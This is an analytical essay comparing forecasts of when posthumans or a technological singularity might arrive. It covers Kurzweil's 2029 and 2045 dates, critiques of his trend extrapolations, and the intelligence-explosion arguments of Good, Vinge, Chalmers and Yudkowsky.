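# When posthumans might arrive: twenty-first-century and distant-future forecasts

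## What a posthuman is and what is being dated

Transhumanism is a movement whose members believe it is possible and desirable to use technology to overcome basic human limits, such as ageing and the ceiling on intelligence. They call the beings who might result posthumans. People who expect such beings disagree widely about when they will exist. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects humans to merge with artificial intelligence by about 2045. The British astronomer Martin Rees speaks of centuries, and the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce wrote in 1995 of a project that would take about a thousand years. The twenty-first-century view is that posthumans will exist by 2100. The distant-future view is that they will come later, whether in centuries or in millions of years, if they come at all.

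Forecasters disagree partly about how fast technology will move and partly about which event they are predicting. They have given dates for a machine that outthinks every human, for people with artificially extended brains, and for a world without suffering, and there is no reason to expect these to arrive together.

### The definition and its three routes

The usual definition comes from the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote for the World Transhumanist Association with help from nearly a hundred people, including Pearce. Bostrom (2003) describes posthumans as possible future beings whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that they are no longer clearly human by current standards. He reports that many transhumanists hope to be as far above any living genius as humans are above other primates, to stop ageing, to choose their own moods, and to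 have experiences that present brains cannot support. These ambitions are not criteria, and the definition sets no measurable threshold, so two people can accept it and still disagree about whether a particular being is posthuman.

Bostrom allows three kinds of posthuman. The first is a wholly synthetic artificial intelligence. The second is an enhanced upload. Uploading, or brain emulation, means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer, and engineers could then improve the copy. The third is a biological human with many small augmentations that together amount to a profound change. Bostrom thinks the third kind would probably require either advanced nanotechnology, which means building things to atomic specification, or some mixture of genetic engineering, anti-ageing therapy, memory drugs, brain implants and simpler aids such as wearable computers.

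He also suggests that lifespan alone might be enough, because anyone who stayed healthy and active indefinitely, and kept accumulating memories, skills and intelligence, would probably become posthuman. This is slightly at odds with his insistence, later in the same answer, that becoming posthuman requires radical technological modification of brains and bodies. If lifespan is enough, a cure for ageing would eventually produce posthumans without direct work on the brain, though presumably long after the cure.

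A "transhuman" is a form intermediate between human and posthuman. The futurist FM-2030 introduced the term as shorthand for "transitional human" and listed signs such as prostheses, plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications and frequent world travel. Bostrom doubts that plastic surgery brings anyone closer to being posthuman, and he considers the concept too vague to settle whether people today already qualify. Forecasters cannot usefully date the arrival of something so loosely defined. A transhumanist, by contrast, is a person who advocates transhumanism and need not be physically unusual.

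Critical theorists use "posthuman" in yet another sense, for a rethinking of what "human" means, which involves no forecast. Bostrom insists that nobody becomes posthuman in his sense by adopting a new self-conception. He added that, as of 2003, humans had no way to become posthuman.

### A threshold for a whole civilisation

The FAQ definition applies to individuals. Some years later Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a test for societies instead. A civilisation has reached what he calls a posthuman condition if at least one of the following holds:

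- its population exceeds one trillion persons;
- life expectancy exceeds 500 years;
- a large fraction of people have cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum;
- most people, most of the time, have near-complete control over their sensory input;
- psychological suffering has become rare among humans;
- some other change has occurred of comparable size or depth.

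If a person's risk of dying stays the same every year, their average remaining life is one divided by that risk, so a life expectancy of 500 years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1 in 500. Bostrom notes that somebody who permanently kept the mortality of a 20-year-old could expect to live about a thousand years. Halting ageing at 20 would therefore give a life expectancy of twice the 500-year threshold, even without reducing deaths from accidents or violence. World life expectancy was 67 when he wrote. The population threshold is about 110 times the roughly nine billion people that demographers then projected for 2050.

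On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, the cognitive threshold is 30 points above the cleverest person alive. That is a large gap, but far smaller than the one between humans and other primates, which transhumanists in the FAQ aspire to match.

Bostrom points out that none of these conditions requires a change in human nature. He wanted a concept of technological or economic development, whatever the cause. A trillion people biologically identical to those alive now, living in space colonies, would qualify. So would an ordinary population that spent most of its waking hours in a fully controllable virtual reality. Neither society would need to contain any posthumans in the FAQ's sense. Conversely, a single superintelligent machine in a laboratory could be a posthuman in a civilisation that met none of the thresholds. A date for posthuman beings is therefore not automatically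 a date for the posthuman condition. Bostrom concedes that his list is vague and arbitrary, and its last item admits almost anything big enough, so the list is better suited to sketching scenarios than to judging whether a forecast has come true.

### Which event the forecasters are dating

The choice of route can move one forecaster's date by decades. In the FAQ, Bostrom reports that many but not all transhumanists expected superintelligence in the first half of this century. By superintelligence he means an intellect that radically outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Some transhumanists would like to become superintelligent themselves, which he calls "obviously a long-term and uncertain goal". If a machine counts as a posthuman, the question is when superintelligence will come, and evidence about computing matters most. If only altered humans count, the date depends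 more on how quickly biologists learn to control ageing and neuroscientists learn to copy or extend a brain.

Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer* gives dates for both machines and altered people. Extrapolating from the falling cost of computation, he expects a machine to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, conversing by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. Any such machine, he thinks, would already far surpass the best humans in most fields. During the 2030s he expects people to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to computers in the cloud. By 2045 these connections would have extended human minds many millions of times over. Kurzweil can therefore be read as forecasting posthumans for about 2029 if machines count, or for the 2030s or 2045 if only altered people do.

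Kurzweil reserves the word "singularity" for the end of this sequence. In general use a singularity is a period of technological change so fast that it abruptly ends the human condition as we know it. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' summary of his 2005 book, reports that he ruled out the early 2030s because intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough, and chose the mid-2040s because the computing capacity built each year would by then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was when he wrote the book.

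In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might appear: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building it from scratch. His forecast covered all four routes, so either a machine or an enhanced person could fulfil it. He expected the breakthrough within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

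Vinge's phrase "Post-Human era" can mislead. He meant the time after humans are no longer the most intelligent beings, and he counted human extinction among its possible features. Bostrom warns against reading "posthuman" this way, as a label for whatever comes after the human era.

Unlike those who would accept a machine as a posthuman, Pearce would not count a digital system even if it outperformed every scientist alive. In his July 2026 essay *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*, he grants that digital AI is likely to astonish us but denies that it can amount to full superintelligence, because he thinks it lacks phenomenal binding, the joining of separate sensations into one conscious scene. The superintelligences he has in mind are organic. They are humans or their descendants with rewritten genes and implanted chips.

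Pearce's best-known forecast, in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), is that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will eradicate the biological basis of suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals, "over the next thousand years or so". Bostrom's threshold is much easier to meet, since it requires only that psychological suffering become rare among humans. Pearce expected something like that far earlier, writing in the same book that genetically programmed joy will be normal "a few generations hence". Citing his thousand years as a forecast for the first posthumans therefore overstates how far off he thought they were.

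Pearce's timescale has also changed. In remarks that The New Atlantis quoted after a transhumanist conference at Harvard, he spoke of the next few centuries, but allowed that a cruelty-free world might be technically possible sooner if the singularity theorists were right. In the 2026 essay, he writes that one might expect timescales of centuries or even millennia, but that recent AI could in principle bring a civilisation of superintelligence, very long life and great happiness within reach "later this century and beyond". He still describes himself in the essay as pessimistic about timescales.

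In *We Should Take the 'Posthuman' Era Seriously*, Rees (2008) wrote that humans themselves could change drastically within a few centuries, though experts dispute the speed. Ten years later, in an interview quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he said that people might design entities with greater capacities than their own in a few centuries, whereas natural selection would need a few thousand centuries to produce a new species. He left open how far those entities would be flesh and blood and how far electronic, which he considered the key question. His figures for machines specifically are similar or a little shorter. *Robots created by aliens will conquer space ahead of humans* (Sulleyman, 2017) reported his view that machines could take over within a few centuries. In an undated piece on the site of the SETI League, a group interested in extraterrestrial intelligence, Rees suggests it may take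 only one or two more centuries.

The gap between the dates for superintelligent machines and altered humans depends on what the machines could do for biology. In the FAQ, Bostrom expected a very wide range of applications to follow quickly once both superintelligence and nanotechnology existed. On that assumption, a date for the machines is nearly a date for altered humans as well. Someone who doubts the assumption can consistently accept an early date for the machines and a late one for altered humans.

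### Abrupt and soon

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom calls the claim that humanity will pass abruptly into a posthuman condition the "singularity hypothesis". He observes that its proponents usually also believe this will happen within a few decades, but that the two claims are logically distinct. The change could be abrupt but far off, or gradual but early.

Vinge expected the change soon and thought it might come "in the blink of an eye". He wondered what the world would look like a day or two afterwards. Kurzweil also expects it soon, but more gradually. As Bostrom reads him, he expects general technological progress to accelerate steadily, with no overnight transformation by a runaway machine. Pearce's 1995 programme is gradual and distant. It starts with better mood drugs as a stopgap, followed by gene therapy passed on to children, and eventually the redesign of the rest of the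 living world.

None of these forecasters expects a change that is both abrupt and distant, but Bostrom's account of uploading, which gives no date, shows how one could happen. Suppose nobody emulates a human brain until 2400. Copying the first upload would then take only as long as copying a large piece of software, perhaps minutes or hours, provided there were enough computers to run the copies. Forty doublings would turn one upload into more than a trillion. At an hour per doubling, and counting uploads as persons, civilisation would cross Bostrom's population threshold in under two days.

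The distinction matters for the evidence, because an argument for abruptness may contain no date. The classic case is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he also judged it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against Good's sense of timing but doesn't refute his reasoning about runaway improvement. Equally, a trend line that reaches some striking level in 2045 is no reason to expect everything to change that year.

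Here are the main dates, each with the event its author attached to it.

| Forecaster | When stated | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, quoted by Vinge | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not within the twentieth century |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, in machines or enhanced people | Within thirty years; surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 |
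| Kurzweil | 1999, 2005, 2024 | A machine that passes the Turing test | By 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005, 2024 | The singularity, with human minds extended by AI | Around 2045 |
| Pearce | 1995 | The end of suffering in all sentient life | Over the next thousand years or so |
| Pearce | 2026 | A civilisation of superintelligence, very long life and great happiness | In principle within reach later this century and beyond |
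| Rees | 2008 | The post-human era | Perhaps only centuries away |
| Rees, quoted by Mind Matters | 2018 | Designed entities with greater capacities than humans, organic or electronic | Possibly in a few centuries |

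## Kurzweil's extrapolation to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil offers the most precise dates in this debate, and he derives them from trend lines. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s, he said only that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. He had settled on 2029 by the time of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and he added 2045 in his 2005 book.

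Kurzweil's argument for 2029 is only about machines, and it combines a measured trend in the cost of computing with an estimate of how much computing a brain does. His argument for 2045 is also about people, and much less of it rests on data.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's premise is that technology grows exponentially, multiplying by some factor in each period instead of adding a fixed amount. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) attributes this growth to feedback, in which each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods that are used to create the next stage, much as engineers use existing computers to design better ones. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more money and effort in it, so the growth rate itself rises. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which he thinks accelerated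 in the same way.

Computing is Kurzweil's best evidence. For 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 in constant dollars would buy. On a logarithmic scale, growth at a constant rate makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

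This trend is broader than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019. He thought the broader trend would continue because integrated circuits were the fifth technology to sustain it, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each time one technology reached its limits, engineers had found another. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional molecular circuits, probably made of carbon nanotubes.

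He also applies the law far beyond computing. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (Steady compounding gives nearer 15,000. He seems to credit each decade with the rate it reaches only at its end.)

The evidence for this wider claim is weaker. Kurzweil plots how long ago major events in biological and technological history happened against the time until the next event. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. To answer the charge that he picked convenient events, he overlays fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and finds the same pattern.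 This is a fair answer to the charge of personal bias, but everyone who writes such a list looks back from the present and tends to know recent events in finer detail, so all fifteen lists can make recent gaps look too short.

### From the brain's computing power to 2029

To turn a computing trend into a date for human-level AI, Kurzweil needs an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In 1999 he multiplied about 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he worked from models of particular brain regions instead and settled on 10¹⁶ as enough to reproduce what the brain does, with 10¹⁹ as a cautious upper figure. In a timetable of his predictions printed by Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020, computers can simulate a whole brain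 by 2025, and machines match human intelligence by 2030.

The thousandfold gap between the two brain estimates is about ten doublings, so at one doubling a year it shifts the date by only about ten years. Exponential forecasts are more sensitive to the growth rate than to the size of the target.

Kurzweil accepts that a human-level machine needs software as well as hardware. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his reasoning, he expected researchers to obtain the software by reverse-engineering the brain. Brain-scanning resolution was doubling every year, as was the size of the databases of scans and models. Researchers had also been quick to turn data into working models of brain regions, so he inferred that by the end of the 2020s they would understand the brain well enough to build such a machine. AI Impacts objects that he never converts this progress into years or compares it with the hardware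 trend. The 2029 forecast therefore combines a dated prediction for hardware with a guess about software.

He has also described the 2029 milestone in different ways. In 1999 and 2005 it was a machine that passes the Turing test. *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025), a review of his 2024 book, reports that he now forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses human abilities in all intellectual domains. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated claim that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". Taken literally, that is by far the hardest of the three, since a machine could talk like a person and outperform professors without being able to fix a boiler. Because these descriptions differ, people may well disagree in 2029 about whether he was right.

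### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil contributed a 2006 essay to a symposium in *The Futurist*, which Tucker introduced in *The Singularity and Human Destiny*. He predicted that nanobots, robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream, would begin to extend human minds around 2030. They would add fast artificial connections to the brain's 100 trillion slow ones and link the brain directly to machine intelligence. He expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, slightly before human-level AI, but that year has passed without them.

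Kurzweil supported his forecast with the trend of miniaturisation, in which the working parts of devices shrink more than fourfold in each dimension every decade. This trend can be used to estimate when parts will be small enough, but it is little help in estimating when anyone will build a robot that works safely inside a living brain.

The sum that produces 2045 is separate, and nanobots do not appear in it. It runs like this:

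1. One brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform about 10²⁶.
2. By 2030 the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, enough for a billion machines at $1,000 each.
3. In the early 2030s each of those machines performs at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second. A year's production then has at least the capacity of all human brains together.
4. By the mid-2040s each performs 10²⁶, and a year's production has a billion times that capacity.

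Kurzweil places the singularity at the last step, when machine intelligence reaches a billion times that of all humanity. AI Impacts asks why the threshold should be so high. It might serve as an upper bound, since something drastic ought to have happened by then, but it is unclear why matching all of humanity in the early 2030s would not be drastic enough. At the pace Kurzweil's figures imply, a threshold of a million would bring the date forward by about seven and a half years.

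Kurzweil's other criterion for the singularity, given in *So what is the singularity?*, is that machines redesign themselves so quickly that people without enhancements cannot follow technical progress. He gives 2045 for this too, but the two criteria need not be met at the same time. Research could become too fast for people to follow well before computing capacity passed the billionfold mark, or capacity could pass the mark while laboratories and factories still limited the speed of progress.

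Kurzweil turns a growth in hardware into a change in human beings partly by definition. In the 2006 essay he argues that machine intelligence should count as human, because a human-machine civilisation will have produced it and because it will be based at least in part on the human brain. That makes it natural for him to say, in words quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold".

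For someone who rejects the definition, the calculation implies nothing about altered people unless the brain link works and carries a great deal of information. A slow connection to an enormous computer would give a person the use of a powerful machine without making them posthuman. Even if every figure in the calculation is right, it predicts only when machines will be abundant. It gives a date for posthuman people only if the nanobots or something equivalent arrive by 2045.

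Kurzweil has not backed away from his forecasts in his recent writing. His 2024 book says, "Babies born today will be just graduating college when the Singularity happens," a passage that *At the Cusp of a New Epoch*, on the Blog of the APA, quotes. He also writes a dialogue in which a sceptic called Cassandra asks whether he expects a neural network with enough processing power to exceed all human capabilities by 2029, and he answers, "Correct."

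### How the choice of trend sets the date

Kurzweil projects that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020 and 10²⁶ in 2045, which means computing becomes ten billion times cheaper in 25 years. That is 33 doublings, or one every nine months. His figure of 10¹⁷ for the early 2030s falls well below this path, but he also gives a figure of 10²⁰, which assumes specialised chips and borrowed capacity on the internet and lies close to it. The table shows how the date changes with the doubling time.

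| Doubling time | Growth over 40 years | Year in which a ten-billion-fold rise from 2020 is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months, implied by Kurzweil's figures for 2020 and 2045 | About 10 quadrillion times | 2045 |
| 1 year, his estimate for computing in 2001 | About a trillion times | 2053 |
| 2 years, typical of Moore's law | About a million times | 2086 |
| 20 years, Bostrom's figure for the world economy | 4 times | About 2684 |

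Bostrom suggests that Kurzweil has hand-picked fast-improving technologies, while many others improve much more slowly. Economic growth might be a better index of technology as a whole, because it includes every innovation that raises productivity and weights each by its economic significance. From 2005 to 2045, a quantity that doubles every two years would grow about a millionfold, while the world economy, doubling every twenty years, would only quadruple.

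The last row shows how much the predicted date depends on the index. Measuring progress by computing gives a date in this century, while someone who measures it by economic output could easily end up thinking in centuries, as Rees does. The row is not a forecast, because nobody claims that the economy must grow ten-billion-fold before posthumans can exist.

I think the right index of progress depends on the event being forecast. Computing power is a sensible index for a thinking machine, which runs on computers and does not depend on advances in transport or housing. Bostrom's objection therefore does little to weaken the 2029 forecast. It is much more serious for the 2045 forecast, because altering people's brains also requires progress in medicine, surgery and manufacturing, and rapid progress in chips does not guarantee rapid progress in clinical trials.

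The Australian economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q in *Singularity draft review* (2005), made a similar case from everyday life. He wrote that technological change outside computing and communications had become very slow. The average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier, often moving more slowly. No product of recent biotechnology had matched penicillin or the contraceptive pill, and most of what people called nanotechnology was ordinary electronics with very small parts. By his account, believers in the singularity reply that the coming revolutions will make such bottlenecks irrelevant, since slow cars would not matter to somebody who could transmit an uploaded mind at the speed of light. But this reply assumes the advances whose date is in dispute.

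Quiggin took the computing trend seriously and asked whether its speed would spread to the rest of the economy. His answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. If elasticity is above one, total spending on computing rises as it gets cheaper, because people buy so much more of it. If it is below one, spending falls, and computing eventually becomes a nearly free service in an economy that otherwise continues as before.

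Small differences in elasticity have large effects. Suppose the price of computing falls a millionfold while elasticity stays constant. At an elasticity of 0.9, spending on computing drops to a quarter. At 1.1 it quadruples, and at 1.5 it rises a thousandfold. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge, since only a value very close to one would keep growth on its familiar path. He thought the actual value was slightly above one. His example of fast spread was digital communications, where the rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990. He wrote that a few years of growth at that rate across the economy would make most current economic calculations irrelevant, even if it didn't produce Kurzweil's singularity. He was "unconvinced" that the singularity was near but would not rule out a transformation.

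Quiggin republished the review twice in late 2026. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) added the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The joke fits AI forecasting in general better than it fits Kurzweil, whose predicted singularity was 40 years away in 2005 and is 19 years away now. The post is mainly a reprint and offers no new evidence of a postponement.

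The new introduction to Quiggin's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) applies the old argument to the present AI boom. Either superintelligent agents become real and AI grows until it takes over the economy, or AI radically transforms some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leaves others largely unaffected. Quiggin finds the second outcome a bit more plausible at present but says no one can tell for sure. Under that outcome, a machine could still pass Kurzweil's Turing test in 2029, but the transformation of human life by 2045 would be much less likely.

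### Whether the trends will last

Bostrom also doubts that present exponential trends will continue for four decades, and the physicist Theodore Modis has developed this kind of doubt further. Modis had reduced the lists of great events to 28 milestones, which Kurzweil presents as further evidence of acceleration. Modis interprets them differently, arguing in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

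Forecasters have difficulty telling an S-curve from an exponential because the two look the same early on. A standard logistic S-curve that has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling lies only 1 per cent below a pure exponential. At 10 per cent of the ceiling the gap is 10 per cent, which is invisible on a chart covering many powers of ten. Forecasters can therefore learn almost nothing about where the ceiling is from a good exponential fit to past data.

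Kurzweil agrees that each individual technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new one takes over when the old one flattens, so the combined trend keeps rising. Computing has already gone through five successive technologies, which makes this a reasonable expectation there, but it doesn't guarantee a sixth, and the combined trend could itself be the early part of a larger S-curve. Much of the gain since 2005 has come from running many calculations in parallel on silicon chips, including graphics processors, and carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon.

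Kurzweil's reply is stronger on the physical limits of computation. He calculates that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10⁴² calculations per second without producing significant heat, and the physicist Seth Lloyd puts the maximum near 5 × 10⁵⁰. The forecast for 2045 requires 10²⁶ calculations per second from a $1,000 machine, far below both figures.

Energy is a more pressing constraint. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. At that minimum, a machine performing 10²⁶ calculations per second and erasing one bit in each would draw about 290 kilowatts. The billion machines in Kurzweil's annual production would draw about 290 terawatts, roughly fifteen times the world's present energy use.

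Kurzweil expects engineers to avoid this limit through reversible computing, in which a machine keeps its intermediate results and runs the calculation backwards instead of erasing them. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can work this way, but reversible computers remain experimental. Kurzweil's 2045 date therefore depends on a change in the basic design of computers as well as a continued fall in cost, and the past trend does not show when that change will happen.

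None of this has much bearing on 2029, which is only about three years away. An objection to extrapolating over four decades is much weaker over so short a period, and the computers already built would remain even if the trend ended tomorrow.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a more general complaint in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). He thought that singularitarians, seduced by the power of extrapolation, followed exponential growth to its logical conclusion and then treated that conclusion as something people had to confront. Kurzweil can reply that he offers a mechanism as well as a curve, but the mechanism explains only why growth might speed up, not how fast, and his dates come from the curve. Nordmann's complaint is a reason to be less confident in both dates, but not a reason to prefer later ones.

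Tyler Emerson, who defended Kurzweil at length in the comments on John Q's review, thought that a century of data put the burden of proof on those who expected computing to slow. But he conceded that such trends are much more useful qualitatively than quantitatively, especially for predicting when a singularity might come.

### Whether progress is accelerating at all

Bostrom also questions whether progress is clearly vastly faster now than it used to be, as it must be if it is exponential. He cites Vaclav Smil, a historian of technology, who considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in human history. Those years brought public electricity supply and the petrol-driven car. If the rate of progress had doubled every ten years from 1885, progress in 2005 would have been about 4,000 times as fast. Kurzweil believes the rate doubled more slowly in the past, so his multiple would be smaller,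 but he still could not rank the 1880s above the present.

Bostrom also quotes Smil as saying that the past six generations have seen the most rapid and profound change in 5,000 years of recorded history. The two statements are consistent if innovation rose to a high level in the nineteenth century and then stayed there without continuing to multiply.

Kurzweil's best counter-evidence is how quickly people now adopt inventions. The Web reached a quarter of the population in advanced countries within about a decade. But cheap communications would speed up the spread of even a minor invention, so fast adoption doesn't establish deep change. The dispute is hard to settle because depth of change has no agreed unit. I think Smil's ranking is a good reason to distrust the claim that all technology doubles its pace every decade. It doesn't undermine the computing trend, which has its own measurements,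 so 2029 is again better supported than 2045.

### Software and the complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised the undated part of the argument. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) they accepted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and that such understanding does not grow smoothly. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated, an effect Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. They expected people still to be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

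Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, arguing that the brain's design must be simpler than the finished brain appears, because the genome has to specify it. He estimated that the genome, once compressed, holds about 50 million bytes of information, roughly half of which concerns the brain. The brain looks more complex than its design because it repeats similar structures many times, so researchers need not understand every connection separately. He added that software had also been improving quickly, citing a benchmark on which better algorithms had contributed more than faster processors.

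The genome argument is weaker than it looks. Short instructions can be very hard to follow, and the genome produces a brain only through the chemistry of a developing embryo and years of experience afterwards. We therefore can't infer from the genome's size in bytes how long scientists will take to understand the brain.

For machines, though, both sides were arguing about reverse-engineering the brain, a route that engineers largely bypassed. The developers of today's leading AI systems trained large neural networks on text and other data without first having a theory of human thought. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology specialist who replied to Kurzweil in Tucker's symposium, had anticipated this in 2006. He thought Kurzweil too conservative and expected artificial intelligence to arrive well before nanotechnology made neuron-level brain scans possible. The complexity brake is therefore a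 poor reason to doubt 2029, although Kurzweil could be right about that date partly for reasons he did not give.

Sarosiek doubts the 2029 date on other grounds, including her claim that models such as GPT and Gemini lack common sense. Her evidence includes a 2023 paper on GPT-4, a model that later ones have long since surpassed. She is more persuasive when she criticizes Kurzweil's certainty. She says that the dates reflect "less an empirical projection than a metaphysical conviction", and that he does not satisfactorily explain why earlier predictions missed their dates. Kurzweil's dates could still be correct even if he is far too sure of them.

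The billionfold increase in computing also may not make machines a billion times more intelligent. Quiggin noted that in some tasks, such as weather forecasting, steady improvements in performance require exponentially more computation. If much of intelligence is like that, the thirty doublings that make up a billionfold increase would bring something closer to thirty equal steps of improvement. Those steps might still carry machines far past human ability, but Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 does not show that they would.

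The complexity brake still applies fully to enhancing humans. A developer can train a neural network without knowing how the brain works, but extending a living brain requires knowing a good deal about what each intervention will do to it. John Smart, another participant in the 2006 symposium, largely shared Kurzweil's view of accelerating computation but thought Kurzweil was too optimistic about biology. Smart considered the human body too frail, slow and complex for anyone to push it beyond its natural limits within a reasonable time. He added that by the time people could substantially improve their biology, they probably would not want to, because more interesting technological environments would be available.

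## The intelligence explosion and models of accelerating growth

Kurzweil extrapolates a trend that human engineers have sustained. Good asked what would happen once machines did the engineering, and he did not rely on a trend to answer. If he was right, progress would become faster than any curve fitted to human work predicts soon after the first sufficiently clever machine appeared, whenever that happened.

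### Good's argument

Good's reasoning fits into three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition far surpass people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines.
2. It could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Its successors would repeat the process, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

There is a gap between the last two steps, because a machine could be better than people at design and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers closes this gap for the first generation in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine that designs better than people can make something better than the best machine people can make. If people made that machine, it can therefore make something better than itself. Later generations require the further assumption that each machine improves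 on its maker by enough to improve the design again.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't include a date. He separately forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. In his abstract, he wrote that designing one would require more understanding of the human brain, human thought or both, but he didn't estimate how long that would take. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which describes today's leading AI systems well, although engineers built them with much less understanding of the brain than he thought necessary. He also believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, but that urgency was no reason to expect success.

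### Vinge's hardware premise

Vinge adopted Good's reasoning in 1993 and forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He based this mainly on computer hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. Three of his four routes to such intelligence involved computers, and he thought they depended largely on better hardware. The fourth, biological improvement of the intellect, has little to do with that trend. His window of 2005 to 2030 is therefore effectively a forecast about computers and people closely connected to them.

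He acknowledged how uncertain the target was. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Most expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the two minority estimates differ by about 46 years.

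Vinge thought the singularity might never happen if the gap was that large. Hardware would become too complicated for people to design before it became powerful enough to help them, and its performance would level off in the early 2000s, before the runaway could start.

Vinge also distinguished faster thinking from better thinking. He called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity". He thought strong superhumanity would be more profound, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Faster chips support forecasts of weak superhumanity much better than forecasts of strong superhumanity, which is closer to what transhumanists mean by a posthuman.

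Vinge's preferred route, amplifying human intelligence, raises a difficulty for the whole argument. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. People with that training and equipment have been designing computers ever since, and computers have become much better, but no intelligence explosion has followed. Some feedback from better tools to better designers is clearly compatible with ordinary exponential progress, so an explosion would need stronger feedback.

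### Yudkowsky and the early singularitarians

Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence to bring about a singularity and think that people should act to make it go well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who later became known for warning about AI, at first mainly wanted it to happen quickly. His message *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), which announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity", offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to pursue this goal, and the Singularity Institute followed in July 2000.

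The simplest argument for an abrupt change comes from the 1996 essay, and Chalmers quotes it. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are machines running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three. The total is less than four years, however many doublings there are.

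Those four years begin when machines reach human equivalence, a date that can't be derived from the sum. Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky instead extrapolated hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorsed either the estimate or the argument from hardware.

The four-year sum also depends on every part of the work speeding up along with the designers' thinking. If each new generation of chips also needed six months in a factory running at its usual pace, the thinking time would still shrink towards zero, but the doublings would never come less than six months apart. Growth would then be only exponential. It would be far faster than anything in the history of computing, but computing speed would never become infinite.

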